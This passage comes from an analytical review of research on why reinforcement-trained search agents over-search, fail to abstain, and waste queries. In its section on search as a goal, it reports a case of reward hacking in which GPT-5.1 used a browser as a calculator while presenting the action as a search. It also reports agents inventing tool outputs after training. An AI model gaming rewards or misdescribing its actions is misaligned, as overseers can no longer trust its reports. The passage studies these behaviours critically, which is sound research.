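The habit could become wasteful if the agent later gets a better engine. Jin and colleagues tested agents with engines they hadn't trained on. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0 per cent with BM25, 42.4 per cent with exact E5 and 49.6 per cent with Google. Its score with exact E5 matched that of the agent trained with that engine. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the agent searched less once the first result was usually good enough. Counting its searches would be a simple test of whether agents keep habits learned with a weak engine.

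### Agents that misjudge what they know

An agent that knew when its memory was reliable could skip unnecessary searches even if they were free, though the reward would give it no reason to. An agent that doesn't know this can't skip them safely, whatever the reward. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues found mistakes in both directions. Besides over-searching, Search-R1 made errors on 34.0 per cent of the steps where it relied on memory, and R1-Searcher on 63 per cent. (The test for errors treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, so it will have missed some errors and invented others.)

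Wu and colleagues also looked for a sign of this uncertainty in the search queries. They generated five attempts per question on four multi-hop question sets, using four 3B versions of Search-R1. For each attempt, they recorded the probability of the least likely token in any of its queries. They compared the accuracy of attempts where this probability was higher with that of attempts where it was lower.

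The more confident attempts were more accurate in 10 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. The largest gap was on Bamboogle, where one model scored 0.125 on the more confident attempts and 0.063 on the others. Neither score is possible on all 125 Bamboogle questions, so this comparison probably used a subset. It may have had only 16 questions, since two correct answers and one correct answer would then give these scores. On HotpotQA, a much larger set, the biggest gap was 4.1 points.

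The evidence doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' interpretation of the probability as a measure of how certain the model is about its knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer without searching and what it has to look up. A token in a query can be improbable because the query could be worded in two ways or because the token is part of an unusual name. A model can also assign high probability to a query for a fact it could give without searching. And since the analysis relates confidence to accuracy, it doesn't show that less confident attempts contain more needless searches.

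A follow-up experiment supports this doubt. Wu and colleagues continued training a 3B agent, rewarding a correct answer only if every query token had a probability above 0.4. Mistakes from relying on memory made up 34.7 per cent of its steps without a search, compared with 42.0 per cent for an agent that continued training on the ordinary reward. The over-search rate barely differed, at 19.9 per cent compared with 21.1 per cent. If uncertainty in the queries were a major cause of over-search, one would expect a larger difference.

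*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* gives stronger evidence that models misjudge what they know. It found this by grouping questions by how well the model could answer them from memory. It then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, to match tool use to what the model knew. Tool use fell by 82.8 per cent and accuracy improved, which suggests that the models already knew enough to do without many of the calls. But the training could also have taught them a general preference for fewer calls, and the overall reduction doesn't show how much of the change came from that rather than from better self-knowledge.

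Rewarding only the final answer is unlikely to teach the agent to recognize what it already knows. As in the worked example, this training can teach the agent which answers from memory tend to be wrong, but it rarely penalizes a search for something the agent knew. An agent that searches out of habit can therefore look cautious even when it hasn't judged whether it knows the answer.

### When searching stops being free

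In longer tasks, more searching can make an attempt fail. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), tool calls fell early in training as deep-research agents trained with GRPO learned to stay within the length limit. With an answer-only reward, the calls then rose slightly before continuing to fall. *EG-GRPO* (2026) also reports a sharp decline in tool calls under ordinary GRPO, while the answer reward rose.

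In the worked example, if the attempt with four searches reaches the length limit before it can answer, the mean reward falls to 0.6 and the standard deviation rises to 0.49. The right answers now get about +0.82, and the attempt with four searches gets −1.22, the same as the wrong guess. The length limit therefore penalizes searching, even though the reward still has no explicit penalty for it.

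Small agents seldom run out of turns after retrieving the answer. In Liu and colleagues' 3B agent, attempts that ended this way accounted for less than 1 per cent of all the text the model wrote. The limit was five turns, and most questions needed only one or two searches. An agent that may make dozens of calls on a hard question has much more to lose by continuing to search.

The implicit penalty applies to useful and useless searches alike. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the agent trained only on answers cited fewer web pages and met fewer of the criteria for a well-supported answer after reinforcement learning than before. In *EG-GRPO*, the ordinary GRPO agent struggled to increase the share of the needed evidence it found. Both papers interpret these results as the agent taking shortcuts to the answer. For example, an agent can guess from partial evidence, and when the guess is right, GRPO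 rewards the guess just as it rewards a harmless redundant search.

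## Do agents search even where searching cannot help?

Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, asked a search agent what 1+1 is. The agent wrote that this was a straightforward mathematical question and that it would first check whether it needed to search. It then searched for the basic principle of addition in mathematics. The results were about the rule of sum in combinatorics, so it set them aside and solved the problem directly. (Sha and colleagues describe several searches, but the transcript they print contains one.)

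They had trained the agent with ReSearch, a method that rewards answers much as Search-R1 does. To see how common such searches were, they measured the share of questions on which agents searched in four question sets. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, for which Wikipedia is almost no use. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, which models can often answer from memory. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are the usual multi-hop sets. The rows marked "none" are for a baseline called Naive RAG, presumably the same models without reinforcement learning.

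| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | none | 14.7% | 11.7% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| 14B | ReSearch | 55.2% | 31.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 14B | SEM | 0.8% | 0.1% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| 7B | none | 61.6% | 48.0% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| 7B | ReSearch | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 7B | SEM | 14.6% | 1.8% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

After ReSearch training, the 14B agent searched on more than half of the arithmetic problems. It solved 50.4 per cent of them, compared with 83.9 per cent for the baseline. The 7B agent, with the same recipe and questions, almost stopped searching, even on multi-hop questions it couldn't answer without searching.

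Sha and colleagues report that their mixture of training questions, half from MuSiQue and half from MMLU, made ReSearch prone to gradient explosion, in which updates become so large that they can damage the model. The 14B agent's poor arithmetic may therefore result from unstable training and not from its searches. These runs show that training on answers can produce an agent that searches on arithmetic, but not that it usually does. SEM's own reward, which penalizes a search after a correct first answer, almost eliminated such searches in the 14B model.

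### Questions that have no answer

Searching also can't help when a question has no answer to find. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built OverSearchQA, a benchmark of 594 such questions and 594 answerable ones. They matched the two halves by meaning and length so that a model couldn't easily tell them apart by style.

| Kind of question | Number | Unanswerable example | Answerable example |
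|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 292 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | 384 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing context | 512 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which means not giving a definite answer. A model can abstain by responding "I don't know", asking for clarification, or correcting the question's premise.

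A search on such a question isn't always wasted. It might reveal that Georgia is both a country and a US state, or that someone has solved a problem that was open when the model's training data ended. Xie and colleagues therefore don't try to classify each search. They look for over-search in the totals, where it appears as rising cost with little or no gain in correct responses. Their main measure is tokens per correct response:

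$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,n_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model writes $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens (including retrieved text), and makes $n_q$ searches. A response is correct if it gives the right answer or abstains when appropriate.

Xie and colleagues based the weights on market prices, citing $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but the weight for a search looks far too low. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, not the 500 implied by its weight. The measure therefore gives little weight to searches, and it can rise mostly because of longer reasoning or longer inputs.

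### Better answers and fewer abstentions

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. On average, the search tool had both a benefit and a drawback.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correct response | 382 | 765 |

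Right answers rose by 13.3 percentage points and abstentions fell by 7.0. The study reports these as relative changes of 24.0 and 12.8 per cent.

Most of the fall in abstentions comes from one model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight averaged 52.7 per cent without search and 50.2 with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. (The nine rows without search average 53.6 per cent, not 54.7, so the overall fall is closer to 6 points.) The 2.5-point drop is small given the uncertainty in the scoring, since a human annotator agreed with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 84 of 100 responses. Search clearly helped these models answer, and it reduced abstention only slightly for most of them.

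Published examples suggest that search can do harm by turning up speculation that the model then repeats as an answer. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, for example, Kimi-K2 answered without searching that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it named the Richat Structure in Mauritania as the most promising site and gave its latitude and longitude.

Such results are common because people rarely write documents about what nobody knows. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained about 90 per cent of the time or more when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, but at most 20 per cent of the time when none did. The two groups contain different questions, so part of this gap may reflect how obviously unanswerable each question was.

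### More searching without more correct responses

Xie and colleagues estimated excess searching by taking the questions that six models had answered correctly and making each model answer again after fewer searches. They counted the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct answer as the number needed. On average, the models made 0.62 searches per question and needed 0.36, so they searched about 70 per cent more than necessary. The small agents in *SAAS* searched much more, averaging over two searches per question after training on answers alone.

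OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini shows the clearest sign of diminishing returns. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of search turns from 0 to 19. In the table, the share of correct responses is averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Maximum search turns | Correct responses | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
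| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Beyond three search turns, o4-mini's cost nearly doubled, but its share of correct responses didn't rise. Right answers on answerable questions peaked at around seven turns, while abstentions on unanswerable ones fell from 52.3 per cent with no search to 46.3 per cent with 19 turns. The model evidently used extra turns when it had them, whether or not they helped. This experiment used o4-mini's built-in search tool, so its costs aren't comparable with those in the nine-model test.

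Xie and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes over-search worse, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the number of tokens per correct response rose from 517 to 1,492. That number includes reasoning tokens, so it would rise even without additional searches. Abstentions fell by only 1.2 percentage points, about seven questions out of 594. In the count of excess searches, o4-mini made half as many searches as GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, and a smaller proportion of them were excess.

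Of the three related OpenAI systems compared, the deep-research version of o4-mini gave the most correct answers and abstained the least. It used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web pages, average token use across six models rose from 733 to 2,607, which they attribute to more searching. The share of correct answers fell only from 71.4 to 70.1 per cent.

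They also placed the test question at the end of conversations of up to nine turns with GPT-4o-mini. If the earlier questions had answers, the model became less likely to abstain on the last one. If none of them did, its abstentions held steady or rose slightly. The cost rose with length in every case, but a longer conversation gives the model more text to read, so the increase isn't good evidence that the model searches more.

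The study compares finished products that differ in size, training data and much else. It doesn't test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of this behaviour comes from rewarding answers.

### The same model before and after training

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured how often a model abstained, before and after training, when searching could not help. They deleted from the Wikipedia copy every passage they could find that gave the answer to a test question, and the prompt allowed the model to abstain. A 7B Qwen2.5 model abstained on 47 per cent of these questions before training, and on between 3 and 14 per cent in three separate runs after at most 100 steps with the Search-R1 recipe.

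The reward explains this fall well, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. But even before training, the model couldn't reliably recognize missing evidence. All the models that Yang and colleagues tested, trained or not, abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. So many of the untrained model's abstentions must have been on questions it could have answered by searching.

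In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found that agents almost never abstained. Their 7B agents abstained on fewer than 2 per cent of questions after training on answers alone. When they gave a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions and got none right.

GRPO's arithmetic probably explains why so small a reward had so large an effect. Suppose that in a group of $G$ attempts, $k$ abstain and the rest answer wrongly. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts that abstain an advantage of

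$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

The size of the reward for abstaining cancels out. In a group with one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, whether the reward for abstaining is 0.05 or 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a penalty on wrong answers. Early in training, when most groups contain no right answer, almost every update from a group with varied rewards would favour abstaining.

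These experiments isolate how training affects abstention but not how it affects searching, because an agent that guesses when the evidence is missing may have searched once or four times first.

### Three explanations

If searches carry no penalty, searching often might be a sensible policy. The agent might also misjudge what it knows, or it might have learned a habit that was rewarded in training and persists where it doesn't help. All three could be true of the same agent, but each implies different conditions under which it will stop searching.

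The case for a sensible policy is strongest on factual questions. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, ran a DeepSeek model repeatedly from the same starting point, with and without permission to search. On 400 multi-hop questions, permission to search raised the share of right answers from 69.4 to 73.6 per cent and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. If tokens cost nothing, always allowing search is the better of the two policies. If a thousand tokens cost $\lambda$, measured in units of one right answer, the policies break even at

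$$\lambda = \frac{0.7356 - 0.6938}{6.829 - 1.069} \approx 0.0073$$

If tokens cost $1 per million, allowing search is worth the cost on average when a right answer is worth more than about 14 cents.

An agent could do better by searching only on questions where it helps, but those questions are hard to identify. Ning and colleagues found that the benefit of searching varied widely across a larger set of 1,632 questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points. Their predictors, fitted to the outcomes of earlier runs, explained less than 2 per cent of that variation, and training simple predictors on as many as 1,100 questions barely helped. Until agents can predict the benefit better, searching on every factual question is a reasonable default.

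That argument doesn't apply to a question like 1+1, where anyone can predict that a search won't help. The lack of a penalty for searching explains why training doesn't remove such a search, but not why the agent makes it.

One possible cause of unnecessary calls is that models misjudge what they know. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* measured how often models could solve mathematics problems alone, using 1,024 attempts per problem, and compared this with how often they called tools. Tool use didn't fall consistently as the models' own success rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved alone more than 90 per cent of the time, while some models often made no call on problems they nearly always got wrong.

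This shows that tool use doesn't track ability, but not why. A model may misjudge a problem, or it may represent it correctly as easy and call the tool anyway. The 1+1 transcript looks more like the latter, since the agent described the question as straightforward just before searching. (A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour.)

Xie and colleagues' attempts to reduce over-search also suggest that misjudgement isn't the whole explanation. When they added a short warning to the prompt that the question might be unanswerable, correct abstentions across six models rose from 50.2 to 60.2 per cent, right answers fell by only 1.5 points, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. The models could evidently recognize many unanswerable questions but treated them as answerable unless the prompt warned that they might not be.

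A habit learned in training would explain the searches on arithmetic problems more directly. The 14B agent in SEM trained on multi-hop questions where searching helped, and its search rate then rose on GSM8K, which wasn't part of its training. But the 7B agent's search rate on the same problems fell to zero, and two unstable runs can't establish a general tendency.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that a trained habit can survive a change in reward, though the habit they studied was answering, not searching. They first trained an agent to imitate a stronger model's search transcripts, then used reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions mixed in. Even when 30 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent abstained on only 1.8 per cent of test questions. An agent trained from scratch on the same mixture abstained on 52.2 per cent. The likely reason is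 that the first agent almost never tried abstaining, so training rarely had an abstention to reinforce. An agent that searches on every question could keep doing so for the same reason.

### Is search ever a goal in itself?

Goal misgeneralization is a stronger version of the habit explanation. An agent learns to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one during training, and it keeps pursuing that goal competently when the two differ. In a standard example, an agent learns to play a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the agent still runs to the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout, but during training the agent could get it by aiming for either the coin or the end of the level.

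A search agent could learn to pursue searching for its own sake because searching and answering correctly went together in training. Unnecessary searches alone don't show this, since a simple habit would also produce them. Stronger evidence would be an agent that gave up right answers to search more, or that got around a block on searching when it already had the answer.

None of the studies discussed here shows that agents search even where searching cannot help, and Yang and colleagues found behaviour that points the other way. They planted eight passages that stated an answer to each question, and the released Search-R1 agent's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to about 1.9, whether the planted answer was true or false. The agent stopped sooner once it had an answer, as one would expect if it searched in order to find one. It often stopped too soon, before reaching the genuine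 evidence.

The closest case from a commercial model is "calculator hacking", described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. This was the most frequent misaligned behaviour the researchers measured in the GPT-5 series. They classify it as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. The article doesn't explain what in the training produced the behaviour. If the reward favoured browser use for its own sake, the model would have learned what was rewarded rather than misgeneralized a goal.

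### Pricing search, removing it or making it useless

The three explanations predict different behaviour when conditions change after training, assuming that the agent is not trained further and can detect the change, for example because the prompt states a price.

| Explanation | Search has a price | Search is unavailable | Search returns nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | Makes only searches that are worth the price | Answers from memory where it can | Soon stops searching |
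| Misjudged knowledge | Cuts needed and needless searches alike | Abstains on questions it could answer | Gives up answers it already had |
| Habit | Changes little | Tries to call the missing tool or invents its results | Keeps searching |

Researchers have mostly tested search penalties by applying them during training, which could reduce searching under any of the three explanations. GRPO also makes the effect of small penalties hard to control. If every attempt in a group is correct, their rewards differ only by the search penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference. *SAAS* reports that fixed penalties fail to set a reliable search boundary while the model is still changing. None of these studies told a trained agent how much each search would be penalized and then counted its searches, which would be a better test of the sensible-policy explanation.

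*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what happens when search is removed. It gave models requests that they could fulfil only with a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a named village, but provided no tools. A 7B Qwen2.5 model invented a tool or its output in 34.8 per cent of cases before reinforcement learning on tool use and in 90.2 per cent afterwards.

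A habit that persists after the tool is removed may explain only part of this, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with no tools, also increased the inventions. Training on the same tool tasks without a written reasoning step raised them only to 41.4 per cent. Yin and colleagues therefore link the increase to the reasoning step more than to practice with tools. The tools were also general, and a model couldn't have fulfilled the requests from memory. A closer test would remove search from a trained search agent, give it questions it can answer alone, and count how often it still writes a query.

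The agent that stopped searching when trained with random passages shows that training can prevent useless searching, but not what an agent does once it has the habit. Xie and colleagues tested already trained models with a noisy collection, which appears to have made them search more. Continuing to search was reasonable because the collection helped, though less than Wikipedia did. The six models correctly answered 70.1 per cent of the answerable questions with the noisy collection, compared with 59.8 per cent without any search.

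LiveBrowseComp came closer to making search useless, and its agents abandoned many answers they knew, as we would expect if agents misjudge what they know. But the collection still contained misleading documents, which could have led even a well-calibrated agent to abandon a right answer. A search engine that returned random passages would avoid that problem. If an agent that had finished training used this engine as often as a good one on questions it could answer without searching, habit would be the most likely explanation.

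## How much searching do deep-research agents waste?

Most of the searches that deep-research agents make on hard questions find no new relevant documents. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* studied six such agents on 830 questions and found that this was true of 77.5 to 93.6 per cent of searches, depending on the agent. This doesn't mean the agents could have skipped all of these searches. Often an agent still needed information it had failed to find, and stopping earlier would not have brought it closer to the answer.

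The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, which LiveBrowseComp also used. This benchmark has a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators had marked the relevant documents, 6.1 on average, and a subset of decisive documents, 2.9 on average, whose content is sufficient to derive the answer.

All six agents used the same retriever and two tools. One tool returned five results per search, with up to 512 tokens of text from each, and the other opened whole documents. Each agent could take up to 128 turns per question. This shared setup makes the six easier to compare than the small agents, whose over-search rates differ partly because each research group used its own judge and prompts. But the six are finished models from different developers, so the comparison can't show how their training rewards affected their searching.

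### Counting searches by what they find

The researchers divide each run into episodes. An episode is one search plus any documents the agent opens before its next search. If $R_k$ is the set of relevant documents that appear in episode $k$, the new ones are

$$\Delta_k = R_k \setminus (R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{k-1})$$

An episode is productive if $\Delta_k$ contains at least one document. It is redundant if it returns relevant documents but the agent has already retrieved all of them, and unproductive if it returns no relevant document.

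"Redundant" has a different meaning here than it has had so far. An episode can be redundant while the agent still lacks half the evidence it needs, and a search made after the agent has enough evidence can count as unproductive or even productive.

In the invented example about the architect of the Sydney Opera House, this test would flag only search 3, which returned the same passages as search 2. Search 1 would count as productive because the test doesn't account for the model's ability to name the architect without searching. Search 4 would also count as productive if the annotators had marked its new passage about Utzon's birth and childhood as relevant.

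| What the episode found | Share of episodes, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|
| A new relevant document | 6–23% |
| Only relevant documents already retrieved | 20–29% |
| No relevant document | 50–70% |

The productive share is low partly because of how it is measured. An episode counts as productive only if it finds at least one new relevant document, and a question has only 6.1 relevant documents on average. gpt-oss-120b averaged 32 searches per question, so at most 19 per cent of its episodes could be productive, however good its queries were. The median run had only two or three productive episodes.

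After agents found their first decisive document, between 57.9 and 74.0 per cent of subsequent episodes added no relevant document, a lower share than for the runs as a whole. These agents evidently searched more productively, while long runs that never found anything raised the overall figure.

This range is the closest available approximation of how much redundant searching deep-research agents do. An answer can depend on several documents, so an agent may need to keep searching after it finds the first decisive one. Some of the later searches were probably failed attempts to find the others.

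Agents that found decisive evidence usually found it early. By the fifth episode, 51.9 per cent of GLM 5.1's runs and 28.8 per cent of Tongyi DeepResearch's had retrieved a decisive document. By the 25th, each agent's share was 4 to 10 percentage points below its final level. The final levels ranged from 59.6 to 86.0 per cent across agents.

The researchers call the episodes after the last productive one the wasted tail. Its median length ranged from one episode for GLM 5.1 to 19 for gpt-oss-120b. A tail of one is close to the practical minimum, because an agent usually can't tell that a search was its last useful one until another finds nothing.

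### The most accurate agent searched least

| Agent | Correct answers | Median searches | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

Searching more doesn't consistently go with answering worse. It does for the agents at the two ends of the table, but not for those in the middle, where Kimi K2.6 searched slightly more than Qwen3.5 and was 14 percentage points more accurate.

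The pattern also mostly disappeared on the open web. The researchers ran four of the agents on 200 questions from the original BrowseComp, using a commercial search service. GLM 5.1 again scored highest, at 64.0 per cent, and made the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 and scored 61.5 per cent. Across the four agents, the correlation between calls and accuracy was only 0.12. Extra searching didn't improve accuracy in either setting, which fits the poor return that Xie and colleagues found for the deep-research version of o4-mini. The evidence that extra searching goes with lower accuracy is weaker.

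Accuracy depended much more on what the searches found. Across the six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of relevant documents retrieved by the 25th episode. Six agents are too few to establish much, so the researchers also compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a decisive document, those agents were right 73.8 per cent of the time and the others 2.2 per cent.

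The 2.2 per cent measures how often the agents gave a right answer without decisive evidence, not how often they knew one. The researchers treat it as a limit on how often the agents could have answered from memory, which would make searches for known answers rare on this benchmark. The true share may be higher, because agents in LiveBrowseComp abandoned many answers they knew when they couldn't confirm them. A memory test of these six agents would help, but the researchers didn't run one.

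Search counts also don't show whether an agent sends its queries together or one at a time. GLM 5.1 sent 1.87 queries per search turn on average, so its roughly 20 searches took 10.6 turns. gpt-oss-120b sent one at a time and needed 31.8 turns. When an agent sends two queries together, it can't use the results of one to decide whether to send the other. If both return the same document, the overlap is wasteful, but the agent could have avoided it only by writing more distinct queries.

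### Unproductive searches and avoidable ones

A search is unproductive if it finds nothing new. It is avoidable if the agent could have made a better choice with what it knew at the time, by answering, giving up or trying a different query. The relevance labels identify unproductive searches but not avoidable ones.

One BrowseComp-Plus question describes a region through clues such as the height of its capital's tallest buildings, its population growth and the year its governor married. The region is Idaho, and the answer is its state bird, the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 checked the clues against candidate states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and reached Idaho after 37 searches. The searches about Texas or Arizona probably returned none of the documents marked as relevant, so the measure would count them as unproductive, but they let the agent rule those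 states out.

GLM 5.1 made 38 searches on the same question and got it wrong. It misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away the clues that didn't fit. The two runs were almost equally long, so their length doesn't indicate which agent was making progress.

On another question, GLM 5.1 did better than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches, changed direction 54 times, and never identified the author it had to find. GLM 5.1 found the answer in 37 searches by first focusing on the person who had interviewed the author. Many of Kimi K2.6's searches were therefore avoidable in the sense that better queries were possible. Stopping Kimi K2.6 after 37 searches would have saved money but not produced an answer.

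*Diagnosing Search Behavior* finds that wrong runs were on average 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. They found their last new evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than correct runs did, so most of the extra length came after that point. Between 48 and 64 per cent of the wrong runs never retrieved a decisive document, so the researchers see the continued searching as a reasonable response to earlier searches that failed, and not just as a failure to stop. Wrong runs are longer partly because an agent without an answer keeps looking for one.

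Long runs can also start with an early mistake. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 and human experts to find the point at which each failed run became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78 per cent of failed runs reached that point while the agent was still choosing what to look for, and later tool calls tended to reinforce the wrong choice. On GAIA, the figure was only about 6 per cent, so the pattern depends on the kind of question.

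Their remedy, HypoSearch, needs no training. When several directions look plausible, it has the agent propose up to five hypotheses, investigates each separately within a limited budget, and compares the evidence before choosing. On a small subset of BrowseComp, it raised the accuracy of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. Every score Zhou and colleagues report for this subset is a multiple of one sixtieth, so it probably contains 60 questions, and the gain would be eight questions.

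HypoSearch made more tool calls than the single run it improved on. It must have used many of those calls to test hypotheses that turned out to be wrong, and a measure based on new evidence would count them against the agent. A fairer comparison is with five complete runs that vote on the answer. Those runs scored 56.7 per cent, and HypoSearch did slightly better with about 29 per cent fewer calls, so some of the extra searching was avoidable, but only by organizing it better.

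Tongyi DeepResearch shows the clearest losses from failing to stop searching. The agent ended 38.0 per cent of its runs without an answer, almost always because the transcript had outgrown the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Search snippets took up 85 per cent of its context, far more than the documents it opened. The published failure rates imply that the agent had already retrieved a decisive document in about 120 of the 315 unfinished runs. Those 120 or so runs account for around 15 per cent of all the questions.

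Stopping earlier would not have produced a correct answer in every one of those runs. The questions Tongyi DeepResearch failed to finish were harder than average, and the other agents answered between 10.5 and 59.0 per cent of them correctly. Still, an agent that has found a decisive document has at least some chance of being correct if it answers before running out of space.

### What a limit on searches would cost

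The simplest way to prevent long tails is to limit the number of searches. The researchers estimated the effect of such a cap from the completed runs, without running any agent again. For a cap of $K$ episodes, the estimated accuracy is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_K = \frac{\text{correct runs that found a decisive document by episode } K \text{, or never found one}}{\text{all runs}}$$

They include the correct runs that never found a decisive document on the grounds that a cap couldn't have deprived the agent of one.

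The agents would keep between 86.3 and 92.4 per cent of their accuracy with a cap of 20 episodes, and between 97.0 and 99.8 per cent with a cap of 40. These figures are based on the assumption that an agent stopped at the cap would give the same answer as in the full run.

That assumption can make a cap look safer than it is. If an agent found its first decisive document at episode 18 and a second at episode 27, then answered correctly, the estimate counts the run as safe under a cap of 20, even though the agent might have needed the second document. The researchers acknowledge that a real cap could lower accuracy further.

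The estimate counts only questions that the agent got right in its full run, but a cap could also produce new right answers. If Tongyi DeepResearch had to answer after 20 episodes, it might get some of its unfinished questions right. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on how many right answers a capped agent would keep, but not on its total accuracy. Running the agents again with a cap would measure that accuracy directly.

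Even taken at face value, the loss of accuracy isn't trivial. An agent that answers 74.1 per cent of questions correctly would lose about 6 to 10 percentage points if it kept 86.3 to 92.4 per cent of that accuracy. The number of searches avoided also depends on the agent. A cap of 20 would leave more than half of GLM 5.1's runs unchanged, because its median is 14 searches, but it would remove 13 of the 33 searches in a typical gpt-oss-120b run. A fixed cap also stops agents whether they are still making progress or repeating themselves.

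### Near-identical queries were rare on BrowseComp-Plus

Stopping an agent that repeats its queries would be safer than stopping it after a fixed number of searches, but these agents seldom repeated a query in nearly the same words. gpt-oss-120b did so in 5.0 per cent of its pairs of consecutive queries, and the other five agents did so in at most 1.5 per cent. Tongyi DeepResearch's rate originally appeared to be 4.8 per cent, mostly because it retried queries that the search tool had rejected for their format.

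These rates come from the strict test described earlier, which uses a similarity threshold of 0.85. The agents searched again for the same material much more often than that test detects. In 20 to 29 per cent of episodes, the search returned only relevant documents that the agent already had. Most of the overlap came from queries with different wording or from repeats that weren't consecutive.

The researchers call repetition the cleanest behavioural predictor of failure, but the evidence is limited. The agent that repeated itself most was also the least accurate, and with only six agents, that one case strongly affects the correlation. On the same question, runs with more repeats were slightly less likely to find a decisive document, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for general differences between agents. Repeating a query may still be a useful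 warning that a run is going badly, but exact repeats are so rare that preventing them would save these agents few searches.

### Repetition in real search traffic

*Agentic Search in the Wild*, the log study mentioned earlier, gives a higher figure from a much larger set of searches. It covers 14.44 million requests made from June to December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a search service that outside developers can connect to their agents. Because the service searches fixed copies of the web, the researchers could repeat the queries later and see what each had returned.

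*Agentic Search in the Wild* groups the requests into 3.97 million sessions. It uses a language model, GPT-5 nano, to classify each move from one query to the next in a sample of sessions with two to ten queries. On a test sample, a second model gave the same label about 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between consecutive queries, both in their words and in the documents they returned.

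| Move | Share of moves | Overlap in words | Overlap in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to another aspect of the topic | 37.1% | 25.1% | 7.4% |
| Repetition or near-repetition | 32.2% | 81.6% | 78.2% |
| Narrower query | 21.8% | 40.1% | 22.6% |
| Broader query | 9.0% | 44.7% | 23.5% |

When two lists of ten results overlap by 78 per cent, they share nearly nine documents. A typical repeated search therefore returned about one new document in ten, while a search on a different aspect returned about nine.

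Repetition was most common in fact-seeking sessions, where it made up 33.7 per cent of moves, compared with 18.2 per cent in sessions that required analysis. By the ninth step of fact-seeking sessions, it had risen to 42.7 per cent. Only long sessions reach a ninth step, and those may have been repetitive from the start, so the increase may not mean that agents become more repetitive as they go on.

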